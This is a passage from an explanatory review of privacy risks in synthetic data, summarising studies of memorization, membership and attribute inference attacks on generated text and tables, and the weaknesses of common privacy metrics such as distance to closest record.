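and the same for group B with the models reversed. This is the counterfactual test for memorization, applied to people instead of documents. It needs no assumptions about how common a name is, because the model that never trained on a group shows how often coincidence produces a match.

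The result would be clearest if the software checked facts that are hard to guess, such as phone numbers. If each name belongs to one person in a million and phone numbers are random, comparing ten million profiles with a group of 10,000 people would produce an expected 0.00001 or so matches on both name and number by chance. Even two or three matches would then be convincing evidence of memorization. Email addresses would be a poor choice because a model can often construct them from the name. The software should also look for real phone numbers next to the wrong names, which a search for correct pairs of name and number would miss.

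If the test finds no matches, the researchers should give each model the names of the people it trained on and ask for their phone numbers. If a model can supply thousands of the numbers but none appeared in ten million invented profiles, then memorized details rarely appear when nobody names the person. If it can't supply any, the test would mostly show that the model was too small to memorize them, and would leave the question unanswered for a large commercial model.

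The main obstacle is the cost of training two models large enough to memorize many people. Starting with the *Hubble* models would reduce that cost because the pairs already exist. Researchers could have them write biographies of unnamed people and count how often the output includes details of the fictional people in the training data, such as Dora Sloan's email address. One of the smaller models was trained with only the privacy-related texts inserted, so using it would rule out any effect of the inserted books and test questions. The weaknesses are that the fictional people's biographies all follow a few fixed patterns, and that these models haven't had chatbot training, so they continue a text instead of following a request.

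A dataset's creators could run a weaker test without training a model. They could search a large archive of web pages for each name in their profiles together with its phone number, then repeat the search after randomly swapping phone numbers between profiles with the same area code. Coincidental matches should be about equally common before and after the swap. If the original pairs appeared more often than the swapped ones, the models had probably memorized some of those pairs. *Privasis* has 1.4 million records that could be tested this way, compared with the roughly 1,000 checked in its web searches.

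## Do synthetic people made from real records expose the people in them?

Synthetic people made from real records can expose the people in those records. The evidence for this is stronger than for people a model invents without being given records, because researchers know whose details went into the prompt or training set and can compare the output with records they held back. But most successful attacks reveal less than the word "expose" suggests.

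An attacker might learn that someone was in a dataset, or might learn something about that person. Membership inference reveals only the first. This adds little if the attacker already has Marian Holt's complete medical file, unless the dataset covers a single illness. Synthetic patients expose her traits if someone who knows only her age, job and town can learn her diagnosis from a synthetic record derived from hers.

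### What survives when a model rewrites a real person?

Seeded generation mixes details from the real record with details the model makes up. Amidei and colleagues gave their models only the answers to 24 yes-or-no personality questions and asked for eight further attributes, such as age, race and occupation. The answers came from GPT-4o, which had filled them in to represent a group that was 79% female. Yet only 26% of the personas GPT-4o wrote from those answers were women, and 99% were white. If the respondents had been real, the invented attributes would have revealed nothing about them.

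The personas largely kept the personality traits shown in the respondents' answers. Twenty-four yes-or-no answers allow about 17 million combinations, so a respondent's complete set could be close to unique. Someone who already had a respondent's answers might recognise the persona, but would learn only that the respondent had taken part.

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presents Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent derived from web data. The researchers compare its size to 13% of the world's population, but the personas are descriptions, not records of that many people. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes two methods. One derives a persona from a web text, and the other adds people related to existing personas. From a newspaper profile of Marian Holt, the first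 method might produce "a piano tuner in Dayton who has multiple sclerosis", and the second might add her physiotherapist. Holt's neighbours would recognise her from the first description even without a name, but the physiotherapist's persona retains almost nothing about her.

People who reuse a persona may not know which page it came from. *Polypersona* (2025) took 200,000 Persona Hub personas, narrowed them to several thousand and turned them into survey respondents. A true detail that remained after the first rewrite could pass into the new dataset and appear next to opinions a model made up.

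Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, had a model write biographies of fictitious people, using real Wikipedia biographies as references. They wanted subjects that a model couldn't already know about, so they discarded every biography whose subject shared a name with a Wikipedia entry. Because this filter checks only names, it keeps a real person's life story if the name has been changed, and it discards an entirely invented one if the name happens to match an entry. Keeping real life stories matters little when the people are already in an encyclopedia, but the same filter would protect hospital patients poorly.

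Removing identifiers before the rewrite, as the *Synthia* pipeline does with Bluesky posts, has a similar weakness. A user's posts about tuning pianos, living in Dayton and starting a new drug would all remain. The graph of interactions could also help someone recognise a user whose friends they know. The shared format in *MatrAIx* has 1,290 dimensions, and the more of them a real text fills in, the fewer people fit the resulting persona.

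Rewording records may not do much to protect the people in them either. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, whose seeds include Reddit posts about financial hardship, argues that rephrased text remains open to membership inference because it keeps most of the original meaning. That is plausible, but the paper supports it only by citing Carlini and colleagues' GPT-2 study, which didn't test rephrased text.

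### Tracing a synthetic post to its author

*Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets* (Tari and Iamnitchi, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what synthetic posts retain from real ones. The researchers took about 116,000 Instagram posts by 132 Dutch influencers, set aside 1,216 to use as seeds, and trained a classifier to recognise who wrote the rest. The classifier named the right author for 81% of the real posts it hadn't trained on.

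Three language models then produced synthetic posts from the seeds. With one prompt, they were told to write new posts that were true to the content and style of the seeds. With the other, they were told to rewrite the seeds in the voice of a 20th-century author, such as Virginia Woolf or George Orwell, without changing their meaning. The table shows how often the classifier still identified the right influencer.

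| Model | Imitation of the examples | Rewrite in a famous author's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 22.2% |

A random guess would be right less than 1% of the time, and always naming the most prolific influencer would be right about 5% of the time if the seeds resembled the full collection. Rewriting therefore removed most of the link to the author, but a substantial part remained, even in text rewritten in Virginia Woolf's voice.

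Writing style is probably only part of the reason. The classifier could also use hashtags, tagged accounts and links, and both prompts told the models to preserve what the posts were about. An influencer who constantly promotes the same brand is therefore easy to recognise even if the writing style changes. Gemini's imitations were the easiest to trace, and they also kept the most hashtags and shared the most topics with the originals.

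The test favoured the attacker because influencers tend to have distinctive habits, the classifier had trained on other posts by every candidate, and the true author was always one of the 132. An attacker also wouldn't know which fifth of the answers were correct, though the classifier's confidence might give some indication.

Authorship attribution links a synthetic text to a real person, so it can expose that person's traits directly. If the post mentions an illness, whoever identifies the author learns who has it. This hardly matters for influencers' public posts. But Tari and Iamnitchi point out that a synthetic version can bring back something its author has deleted, and that repressive governments have severely punished people after tracing anonymous writing to them.

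### Detecting a real text from synthetic ones

In data-trained generation, a developer may release only the synthetic texts and keep the model private. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed that the synthetic texts alone can still reveal whether a particular text was in the training data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on about 43,000 excerpts from movie reviews or 120,000 news items, and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They also made 1,000 test texts, called canaries, and added about half of them to the training data, with 12 copies of each in the main test. An attacker given a canary's text and the synthetic dataset then had to decide whether that canary was in the training data.

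The most successful version of the attack begins by counting pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic dataset. For each pair in the canary, it estimates the probability that the second word follows the first:

probability = (count of the pair + 1) ÷ (count of the first word + number of words in the vocabulary)

The 1 prevents a pair that never appears from getting a probability of zero. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and "piano" appears 20 times. The estimated probability that "tuner" comes next is 7 in 10,020 if it follows "piano" six times, and 1 in 10,020 if it never does. So if training on a text about a piano tuner led the model to write "piano tuner" six times, the attack would rate that pair seven times as probable as if the model had never written it. The attack then multiplies the estimates for all the pairs in the canary to get a signal for it.

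A canary might produce a strong signal only because it is ordinary English. To allow for this, the attacker trains several reference models on similar data, uses each one to generate a synthetic dataset, and computes the canary's signal in each dataset. The canary's score is its signal in the released dataset divided by its average signal in the reference datasets. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of membership. Meeus and colleagues used four reference models and included each canary in the training data of two.

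The reported overall scores for the attack on the synthetic text are 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, where 0.5 is chance. Given one canary from the training data and one that was left out, the attack rates the first as more likely to have been in the training data 71% or 66% of the time. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model scored at least 0.91. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in training to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

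The attack revealed almost nothing except whether the model had trained on a given canary. The attacker already had each canary's complete text, and very little of it leaked into the synthetic data. In a test with 50-word canaries, the synthetic data contained an average of 29.6 of a canary's two-word sequences if the model had trained on it, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared either way. Someone with only the synthetic reviews could hardly have worked out what a canary said.

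The experiment also gave the attacker unusual advantages, since the reference models trained on the same private dataset and the canaries appeared many times. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely have this much information, and they present the attack as a way to audit the worst case. The risk extends beyond reviews and news. Tari and Iamnitchi cite Sarkar and colleagues (2024), who found membership inference feasible on synthetic clinical notes.

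Researchers had attacked image generators, the technology behind synthetic faces, in similar ways several years earlier. As Meeus and colleagues recount, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained their own generator on another generator's synthetic images. It included a discriminator, a component trained to distinguish its training images from newly generated ones, and they used the discriminator's output for a picture as evidence of membership. Hilprecht and colleagues (2019) instead looked for the synthetic images closest to the picture. The line between membership and traits is less clear for faces, because a portrait that closely copies a training photograph shows what a real person looks like, though not their name or illness.

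### Why very strange text leaves less trace

Auditors often make canaries as strange as possible, because a model has to memorize a surprising text to predict it. Stranger canaries were indeed easier to detect when Meeus and colleagues attacked the model itself. When they attacked the synthetic text, strangeness helped at first, but detection fell towards chance as the canaries came to resemble random strings of words.

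This is because the model writes synthetic data in response to ordinary prompts, such as a request for a positive review. To reproduce a canary, it first has to write the canary's opening, and it will almost never start a review with gibberish.

Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that begin with words from a real review or news item and end with something unusual. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start writing the canary, and the unusual ending gives it something to memorize. The table shows the results for canaries that were about equally surprising overall and appeared 16 times in training.

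| Ordinary words at the start | Movie reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Whole text | 0.741 | 0.676 |

A mixed canary did best in both datasets, but its advantage is small and the news results are uneven. The advantage disappears if the attacker can tolerate only 1% false alarms. At that threshold, the attack on the reviews detected 10.1% of the wholly ordinary canaries used in training and 6.9% of the mixed ones with 30 ordinary words.

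Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when most of the people an attacker checks were never in the dataset. If the attacker has texts by 10,000 people and the model was trained on 100 of them, an attack with a 10.1% detection rate would flag about 10 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false.

### Copied digits in synthetic tables

Tables of numbers can be easier to attack than prose because a test result, unlike a sentence, has only one correct wording, its exact digits. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LevAtt, an attack that needs only the synthetic table and the real record to be tested. It converts the record and every synthetic row into strings of characters, then finds the Levenshtein distance between the record and each row, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and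 substitutions that turns one string into the other. If the nearest synthetic row is unusually close, the record was probably in the original data.

A 52-year-old patient with a blood glucose reading of 141.7 and a pulse of 88 might be recorded as "52,141.7,88". The synthetic row "92,141.7,88" is one character edit away, although the ages differ by 40 years. The synthetic row "53,142.1,89" is four edits away, although it describes a much more similar patient. Conventional distance-based privacy scores would normally rate the second synthetic row as closer to the real record, so they can miss digits copied from that record.

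Ward and colleagues first tested seeded generation. They gave each of three models 32, 64 or 128 real rows from a table and had it generate the same number of new ones. They tested each number of rows three times on each of 35 tables, for a total of 315 runs per model. The table shows the average result for all runs and for the 20 runs in which LevAtt did best.

| Model | All runs | 20 most exposed runs |
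|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Picking out the 20 worst cases exaggerates the risk somewhat, but luck can't explain a score of 0.97. In several TabPFN-v2 runs, LevAtt perfectly separated the rows in the prompt from other real rows. In some of those runs, attacks based on conventional distances were no better than guessing. All three models leaked more when the prompt contained fewer rows.

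Data-trained generators generally leaked less. RealTabFormer, a generator built on GPT-2, scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on five tables, even though its training includes a safeguard against copying. Most other fine-tuned language models scored below 0.60. Two conventional generators that don't produce rows as text scored about 0.50, which supports the idea that the leak comes from writing numbers digit by digit. The leak also grew with the size of the release. On one table, RealTabFormer's score was about 0.2 higher when the researchers generated 10 times as many rows as the original table contained than when they generated the same number.

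Some of these tables describe houses or shellfish, so the scores don't measure the risk to patients. A LevAtt attacker starts with the whole record, so the attack reveals only membership. But copied digits could expose traits more easily than small changes in word pairs. An attacker who knows a patient's age and an unusually precise glucose reading might find both in a synthetic row, and another column in that row might contain another of the patient's real results. LevAtt's scores don't show how often such an attack would work.

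### Synthetic records that are close to real ones

In the attack described in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, the attacker looks for the kinds of record that a generator produces most often. The attacker collects many synthetic records, converts them into points in a mathematical space and groups the points into dense clusters. The attacker then takes the medoid of each cluster, the record closest to the middle, and assumes that it will be close to real people's records in the training data.

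The researchers tested six generators on four tables, including one of US census records. GReaT, a generator based on a language model, produced 120 medoids from the census table. For at least half of them, the distance to a real person's record rounded to 0.0000.

This result doesn't establish membership, because every generator trained on the complete table, which left no held-back people for comparison. A medoid describes a typical member of a crowded group, and a census table with 14 attributes contains many people who are nearly alike, so the medoid might be just as close to people the generator had never trained on. A real attacker also couldn't measure the distances without the real records.

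The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. According to its summary, about 45% to 60% of the medoids from GReaT and another generator were within a distance of 0.1 of a real record, on the census table and a table of bank customers. But in the detailed results, GReaT's largest distance on the census table is 0.0685, so all 120 medoids must have been within 0.1. The experiment does show that these generators very closely reproduce common kinds of people, who are usually the hardest to single out.

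### Why unusual people are most exposed

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the records of 10,000 patients, including 400 nurses and one piano tuner. Removing one nurse reduces the share of nurses from 4.00% to 3.99%, which nobody could detect in the synthetic data, but removing the piano tuner eliminates her occupation from the training data. If the generator reproduces the original proportions, a synthetic dataset of 10,000 patients has about a 63% chance of including a piano tuner when the real one was in the training data, and almost none when she wasn't.

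The traits of the only piano tuner in the data are also more exposed than those of any one of its 400 nurses. A synthetic nurse with diabetes could reflect any of the real nurses, or a pattern across all of them. If a synthetic piano tuner has multiple sclerosis, the illness may well have come from the one real piano tuner. It could also have come from someone else, because a generator can combine one person's job with another's illness.

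The standard reference is a 2022 paper by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. Meeus and colleagues cite it for the finding that unusual records leak more from synthetic tables. Tari and Iamnitchi cite its conclusion that synthetic data often repeats the failures of earlier attempts at anonymisation. Tari and Iamnitchi also describe a later attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro (2025) that recovered people's traits, not just whether they were in the original data. It did this by reconstructing unusual records from synthetic datasets that had passed similarity-based privacy checks.

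These findings are compatible with the evidence that very strange canaries leave little trace in synthetic text, because the risk depends on whether the generator would ever write anything like the record. A generator asked for a movie review almost never produces a random string of words, but "piano tuner" is a normal entry in a column of occupations. A doctor's note about the piano tuner might begin like thousands of others and end with a detail that appears in no other note, much like the mixed canaries. The people most at risk are probably those whose records have a typical form but unusual contents.

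An average score can hide the risk to unusual people. If an attack always succeeded on the most unusual 5% of people in a dataset and did no better than chance on everyone else, its overall score would be about 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from chance alone.

### What happens when synthetic text trains another model?

Developers often fine-tune models on synthetic text, partly to avoid using real people's data. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) found that this can make a model more likely to reveal details from its original training data. They had the largest Pythia model continue the openings of 2,220 Enron emails, then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the generated emails. All four models had already been trained on the Enron emails.

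To extract an address, the researchers showed a model five pairs of names and email addresses, followed by another person's name. With the most successful prompt format, fine-tuning raised the number of recovered addresses from 36 to 52 for the smallest model, from 41 to 53 for the next and from 48 to 58 for the largest. Unlike membership inference, this attack recovers a personal detail that the attacker didn't have.

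Akkus and colleagues suggest that the generated emails, which contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, helped the models recall real pairs from their earlier training. Better guessing could explain part of the increase. The researchers counted an address as recovered if it was similar enough to the real one, even if it contained mistakes. The models could also have learned from the generated emails how to build addresses from names. Extraction also increased for OPT, a Meta model that had never trained on emails, so memory of its original training data can't explain that increase.

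The paper describes both the 2,220 seeds and the 1,000 test cases as the first rows of the same dataset. If that is accurate, every test case was also a seed, and real text about those people may have influenced the generated emails. In that case, some of the leakage would come from the seeds rather than from what the models had already memorized.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned another Pythia model on legal exercises written by Llama 3, then tried to tell which court opinions had been in Pythia's original training data. Four membership inference attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.53 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, their best scores across many training settings ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the researchers gave the original model plain court opinions but placed the same opinions inside an instruction template for the fine-tuned one.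 If the effect is real, fine-tuning on synthetic text can expose people who don't appear in that text, and searching it for their names wouldn't reveal the risk.

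## Which privacy tests for synthetic data can be trusted?

No test in common use can show that a synthetic dataset is safe. The most informative tests simulate an attacker and measure what the attacker learns about each person. The easiest tests to run look for copied records, for text that resembles personal details, or for records unusually close to real ones. A bad result on one of these easier tests is a reason to act, but a good result is weak evidence of safety, because data can pass all of them and still expose someone like Marian Holt. Most of the tests described here compare the output with the original records, so they work better for data-trained and seeded generation than for people invented from a prompt alone.

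### Searching for exact copies

The simplest test counts the synthetic records that are identical to a training record. Some matches will be coincidences, so testers also count the matches among held-out records, which are real records that the generator never trained on. The synthetic data pass if they match training records no more often than the held-out records do. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) found that five of 12 synthetic-data companies used this test.

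*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. Its main synthetic dataset contained no copies of the 9,000 training records, but nine of its records matched held-out ones by coincidence. The absence of training records is slightly odd, since chance should have produced a few matches there too, and may mean that the method steers away from real records.

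Removing synthetic records that are too close to real ones can expose the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 100,000 synthetic datasets from a simple two-dimensional distribution and removed every point too close to a real one. This left visible holes that showed exactly where the isolated real points were. In data with many columns, this attack works only if the attacker targets particular records.

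Passing an exact-match test shows only that the generator copied nobody's record in full. Changing Marian Holt's age from 52 to 53 would be enough for her record to pass. An attacker also doesn't need a full match. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on ten health datasets with 20 columns each. The attacker declared someone a member of the training data whenever a synthetic record matched that person on a chosen set of columns, and they tried all 1,048,575 possible sets. On average, the attack became less successful as it used more columns, and matching on all 20 was far less successful than matching on the best smaller set. A test that compares whole records can therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with a few facts.

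### Scanning for personal details

A PII scan uses software to count items such as names and email addresses in synthetic text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* reports rates of 0.5% to 1.2% from scans of 1,000 samples each, or only 5 to 12 samples per scan. With numbers that small, chance could explain much of the difference between models.

The scan also counts details that belong to nobody, so the researchers treat the rate as a proxy for how often models write sensitive-looking text. They still conclude that the rate indicates "minimal privacy risks", which doesn't follow.

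The details a scan misses are more worrying. The pipeline in this study masks recognisable PII in the seeds and again in the finished text, so a low rate of detected PII mostly shows that the masking worked. Quasi-identifiers such as a job and a town can pass through both steps. According to the paper, an attacker could also piece together a profile from rare details repeated across many samples, but its tests don't cover this.

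A scan would be much more informative if researchers then checked each flagged item against the private data. An email address that also appears in a seed is very probably a leak, while one that appears in no seed was probably made up or came from the model's original training.

### Distance to the closest record

Distance to closest record, or DCR, is one of the most popular privacy scores for synthetic tables. For each synthetic record s, it is the distance to the nearest real record x in the training data:

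DCR(s) = minimum over all training records x of distance(s, x)

The distance to the closest record usually combines the differences in numerical columns with the number of other columns that don't match. Testers then summarise the distances across the dataset by their average or their 5th percentile, the value that 5% of them fall below. The synthetic data pass if they are at least as far from the training data as held-out real records are. A related score, the nearest neighbour distance ratio, divides each distance by the distance to the second-closest record.

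Suppose a clinic trains a generator on five patients' records, and the distance between two records is the difference in age plus one for each other trait that differs.

| Synthetic patient | Closest training patient | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 34, nurse, asthma | 31, nurse, asthma | 3 |
| 41, teacher, diabetes | 38, teacher, diabetes | 3 |
| 48, nurse, diabetes | 45, nurse, diabetes | 3 |
| 64, driver, asthma | 60, driver, asthma | 4 |
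| 53, piano tuner, multiple sclerosis | 52, piano tuner, multiple sclerosis | 1 |
| Average | | 2.8 |

Five held-out patients, all nurses, teachers or drivers, have distances of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.0. The synthetic data pass easily when the test compares averages, and they also pass when it compares the smallest distances, which are 1 in both groups. But a distance of 1 between two nurses reveals nothing, because there are many nurses, whereas anyone who knows Marian Holt's job can learn her illness from the last row.

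The problem gets worse in larger datasets. With 10,000 synthetic records, the 5th percentile depends on roughly the 500th-closest record, so several hundred near-copies could go unnoticed.

DCR can also exaggerate the risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that real records often cluster together. A synthetic nurse would then be close to some real nurse even if the generator had never trained on that nurse's record.

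### Do datasets that pass resist attacks?

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dataset with a good DCR result is hard to attack. They combined three older types of generator with three datasets of census or bank records and chose 100 unusual people for each of the nine combinations. For each person, they trained 1,000 generators, half with the person's record and half without it, and measured how well an attack on the synthetic data could tell the two groups apart.

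In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the DCR test, the exact-copy test and the distance-ratio test. The highest failure rate in the other two was 12%. Yet the attack, which would score 0.5 by chance, scored at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the people in most combinations, and above 0.8 for some. In the combination with the 12% failure rate, leaving out the datasets that failed did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

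Choosing unusual people could have exaggerated the problem, so the team repeated one combination with all 1,000 people in the training data. The attack scored at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200, although every dataset had passed all three tests.

The average distance didn't work as a graded score either. The team trained ten generators of each of two newer types, both diffusion models, and compared the average distance with the success of two attacks. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. They would have been clearly negative if greater distance meant better privacy.

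Distance to closest record (DCR) can miss signs that a person's record was used to train a generator. In a table from the 1994 US census, only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Generators trained with that record produced the value in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. An attacker can therefore detect that the record was used in training by looking for that value. DCR barely reflects this leak because country is just one of 15 columns, and the synthetic records with that value aren't even the closest ones to the real person's.

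Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed datasets that obviously leak private data but pass the privacy tests. One contains every unusual training record with an imperceptible change, plus one ordinary point repeated five times for every training record, so that the repeated point dominates the statistics. Another is a copy of all the held-out records. It publishes real people's data, but it passes because its distances to the training records are identical to those of the held-out records.

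They also built an attack that recovered between 78% and 100% of the unusual training records in tests with five generators and five datasets. This figure reflects the danger of publishing privacy scores more than the danger of synthetic data. The attacker could generate and score thousands of datasets, and used the scores to correct guesses one column at a time until they matched a real record. With only one score report, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in one small table, and most of its guesses were wrong. It recovered none from the other datasets. A company that lets customers score unlimited synthetic datasets against the original may therefore leak real records through the scores.

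### The case for a cheap first screen

It is still reasonable to compute similarity scores, because they require no extra generators and catch gross failures, such as a generator that mostly reproduces its training data. By contrast, the attack that Yao and colleagues used on the older generators has to be trained separately for each person, on the output of another 1,000 generators. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that comparable attacks on a single record took up to 124 hours. A very bad similarity score is a good reason to withhold a dataset before spending money on a better test. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic educational data, uses a nearest-neighbour test in this way and calls it a screening test, "not proof against all attacks".

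People may mistake passing this screening test for proof of privacy. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* lists its target for distance to closest record (DCR) as a minimum of at least zero. No distance can be negative, so every dataset meets that target, including an exact copy of the original.

The objection that strong membership attacks need too much computation and data may also be weakening. *ReMIA* (2026) presents a test that needs much less of both, and its results correlate with those of the stronger attacks. Distances can also be useful as part of an attack. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) uses them to estimate the probability that someone was in the training data, which testers can check against who was actually in it.

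### Counting the people an attacker can be sure about

At any threshold, a membership inference attack has a true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) and a false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags). An overall score summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be useful.

*Finding Connections* (2026) argues that privacy audits should focus on the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low, because an attacker who can confidently identify even a few people is a threat. In the earlier example of an attacker with 10,000 people's texts, about nine in ten flags were false at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.01%, the attack would still flag about 10 members but only about one other person. The overall score could be almost the same in both cases.

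Overall scores can also hide a few exposed people. The attack in *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* had an average score of 0.498, which is very close to chance. But if it had identified three of the 299 members in each test run with certainty, the score would have changed by less than it normally varies between runs. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* also reports only overall scores. Those closest to chance suggest little risk to the typical person, but they can't rule out a few exposed people.

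Yao and colleagues do report confident identifications for the diffusion models. Using only the synthetic data, the attack identified more than 5% of members on most datasets, and more than 10% on some, with no false positives. However, each dataset's test included only 200 non-members. Zero false positives in 200 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, so some of these identifications may be less certain than they look. Measuring very low rates takes thousands of non-members.

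The result also depends on which population the attacker is considering. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a dataset of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. Most membership tests would draw the non-members from the same population, here the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. An attacker guessing at random that one of them is in the dataset would be right 46% of the time, but would already know the diagnosis. If the attacker is instead considering all 322,835 young people in Ottawa, membership would reveal the diagnosis, but a random guess would be right only 0.3% of the time. A test designed for the first situation gives misleading results for the second, which is the one a patient of a multiple sclerosis clinic would worry about.

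### Singling out, linkability and inference

Membership tests don't measure whether an attacker could learn Marian Holt's illness from the synthetic data. Anonymeter, a software tool introduced in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022), comes closer to measuring this. It simulates three attacks based on risks that a European data protection working party set out in 2014.

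In a singling-out attack, the attacker looks for a combination of traits that is unique in the synthetic data, such as a 52-year-old piano tuner in Dayton, and guesses that exactly one person in the original data has it. A linkability attack tests whether the synthetic data help connect two sets of facts about the same person, such as her job and town from a directory and her age and illness from an anonymous survey. In an inference attack, the attacker knows some of a person's traits and uses the synthetic data to guess another trait. *FEST* (2025), which includes all three attacks in its evaluation, gives the example of someone who knows a person's age and ZIP code and wants to know their medical condition.

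An inference test needs a baseline because useful synthetic data improve guesses about everyone. If the data preserve the link between smoking and lung disease, an attacker can better guess whether a smoker has lung disease, even if that smoker was never in the original dataset. Testers therefore compare the attacker's success on people in the training data with success on people held out of it, and count only the excess as a leak.

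Pilgram and colleagues add that the absolute level matters too. An attack that scores 0.9 for members and 0.6 for other people is worrying. They consider scores of 0.4 and 0.1 harmless, despite the equal gap, because both are worse than chance. (The example is a little artificial, since an attacker who was so reliably wrong could reverse the guesses.)

Synthetic data passes these tests if three particular attacks work, on average, little or no better on people in the training data than on people held out of it. That average would barely change if one patient in 1,000 were fully exposed.

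Another weakness of singling out is that someone unique in a dataset, such as its only piano tuner, may not be unique in the city. Pilgram and colleagues doubt that a held-out sample can be used to tell whether they are. People who aren't unique can also be at risk. If the data include two piano tuners and both have multiple sclerosis, an attacker who knows that a certain tuner is in the data can learn the diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs.

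### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Every attack gives a lower bound on the risk. If one attack identifies 5% of the members, the best possible attack would identify at least 5%, and even if it identifies nobody, a better one might still succeed. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three published attacks on the same unusual person's record and the same type of generator, and got scores of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80, so anyone who had tried only the first would have thought the record fairly safe.

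The bound applies to an attacker with the same information as the one in the test. Many tests give the attacker data similar to the original, or knowledge of how the generator works, and a real attacker without these might do worse. Only a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy can limit attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Averages can hide vulnerable people, and testing only those who seem most vulnerable can miss them too. When Yao and colleagues tested all 1,000 people, they found many vulnerable ones whom their selection of 100 had missed. Pilgram and colleagues explain that such selections can fail because a record that is easy to recognise may reveal little. For example, someone with a rare job may have a common illness. They recommend testing everyone first and then looking for the highest risk.

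### What should researchers report?

A panel of 13 privacy experts voted in three rounds during 2024 and agreed on ten recommendations. They advise against using similarity scores on their own as evidence of privacy. They recommend that testers instead report membership and attribute inference, assume the attacker knows only what an attacker plausibly could, and compare the results with an appropriate baseline. Two panellists disagreed with limiting the attacker's knowledge, partly because somebody could know almost any fact.

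The panel was less sure what should count as a pass. One proposal used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who really are members with the share of members who are flagged. It measures how much an attack improves on guessing:

relative score = (F1 of the attack − F1 of guessing) ÷ (1 − F1 of guessing)

The suggested reference point was 0.2, which an attack would reach by scoring 0.68 if guessing scored 0.60. The panel's consensus on this proposal was "uncertainty". The panel also didn't choose between F1 and other measures, so its recommendations don't settle whether everyone should report true positives at a low false-positive rate.

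Official European guidance is moving in a similar direction. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, turns the three risks from 2014 into criteria: no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. Data that meet all three can be "safely considered anonymous", while data that fail one need further analysis. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the wording is less certain elsewhere in the draft. The board would judge an attack by whether its answers are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person from others. A count of confident identifications fits that standard much better than an average distance does.

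Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) warn in *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* that synthetic health data are not necessarily anonymous. They call for a documented assessment of both re-identification and the inference of sensitive facts, though their guideline isn't legally binding.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung propose a simpler rule in their 2026 paper *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*. Researchers who present synthetic data as private should say what kind of attacker they have in mind and which risks they haven't addressed, and should provide at least one form of evidence, such as the results of an attack or separate results for rare groups. Zhao and colleagues also consider the view that finding no leak is good enough in practice, because no privacy assessment is ever complete. They accept that a clean result is informative, but object to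 treating it as conclusive.

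## What reduces the risk?

Differential privacy gives the strongest protection to people whose records go into a synthetic dataset, because it limits how much any attack on the output can reveal about any one of them. It doesn't protect people whose details a general-purpose model had already memorized. When a model invents people from a prompt alone, the simplest precaution is to have ordinary software supply phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that can't belong to anybody.

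### What differential privacy promises

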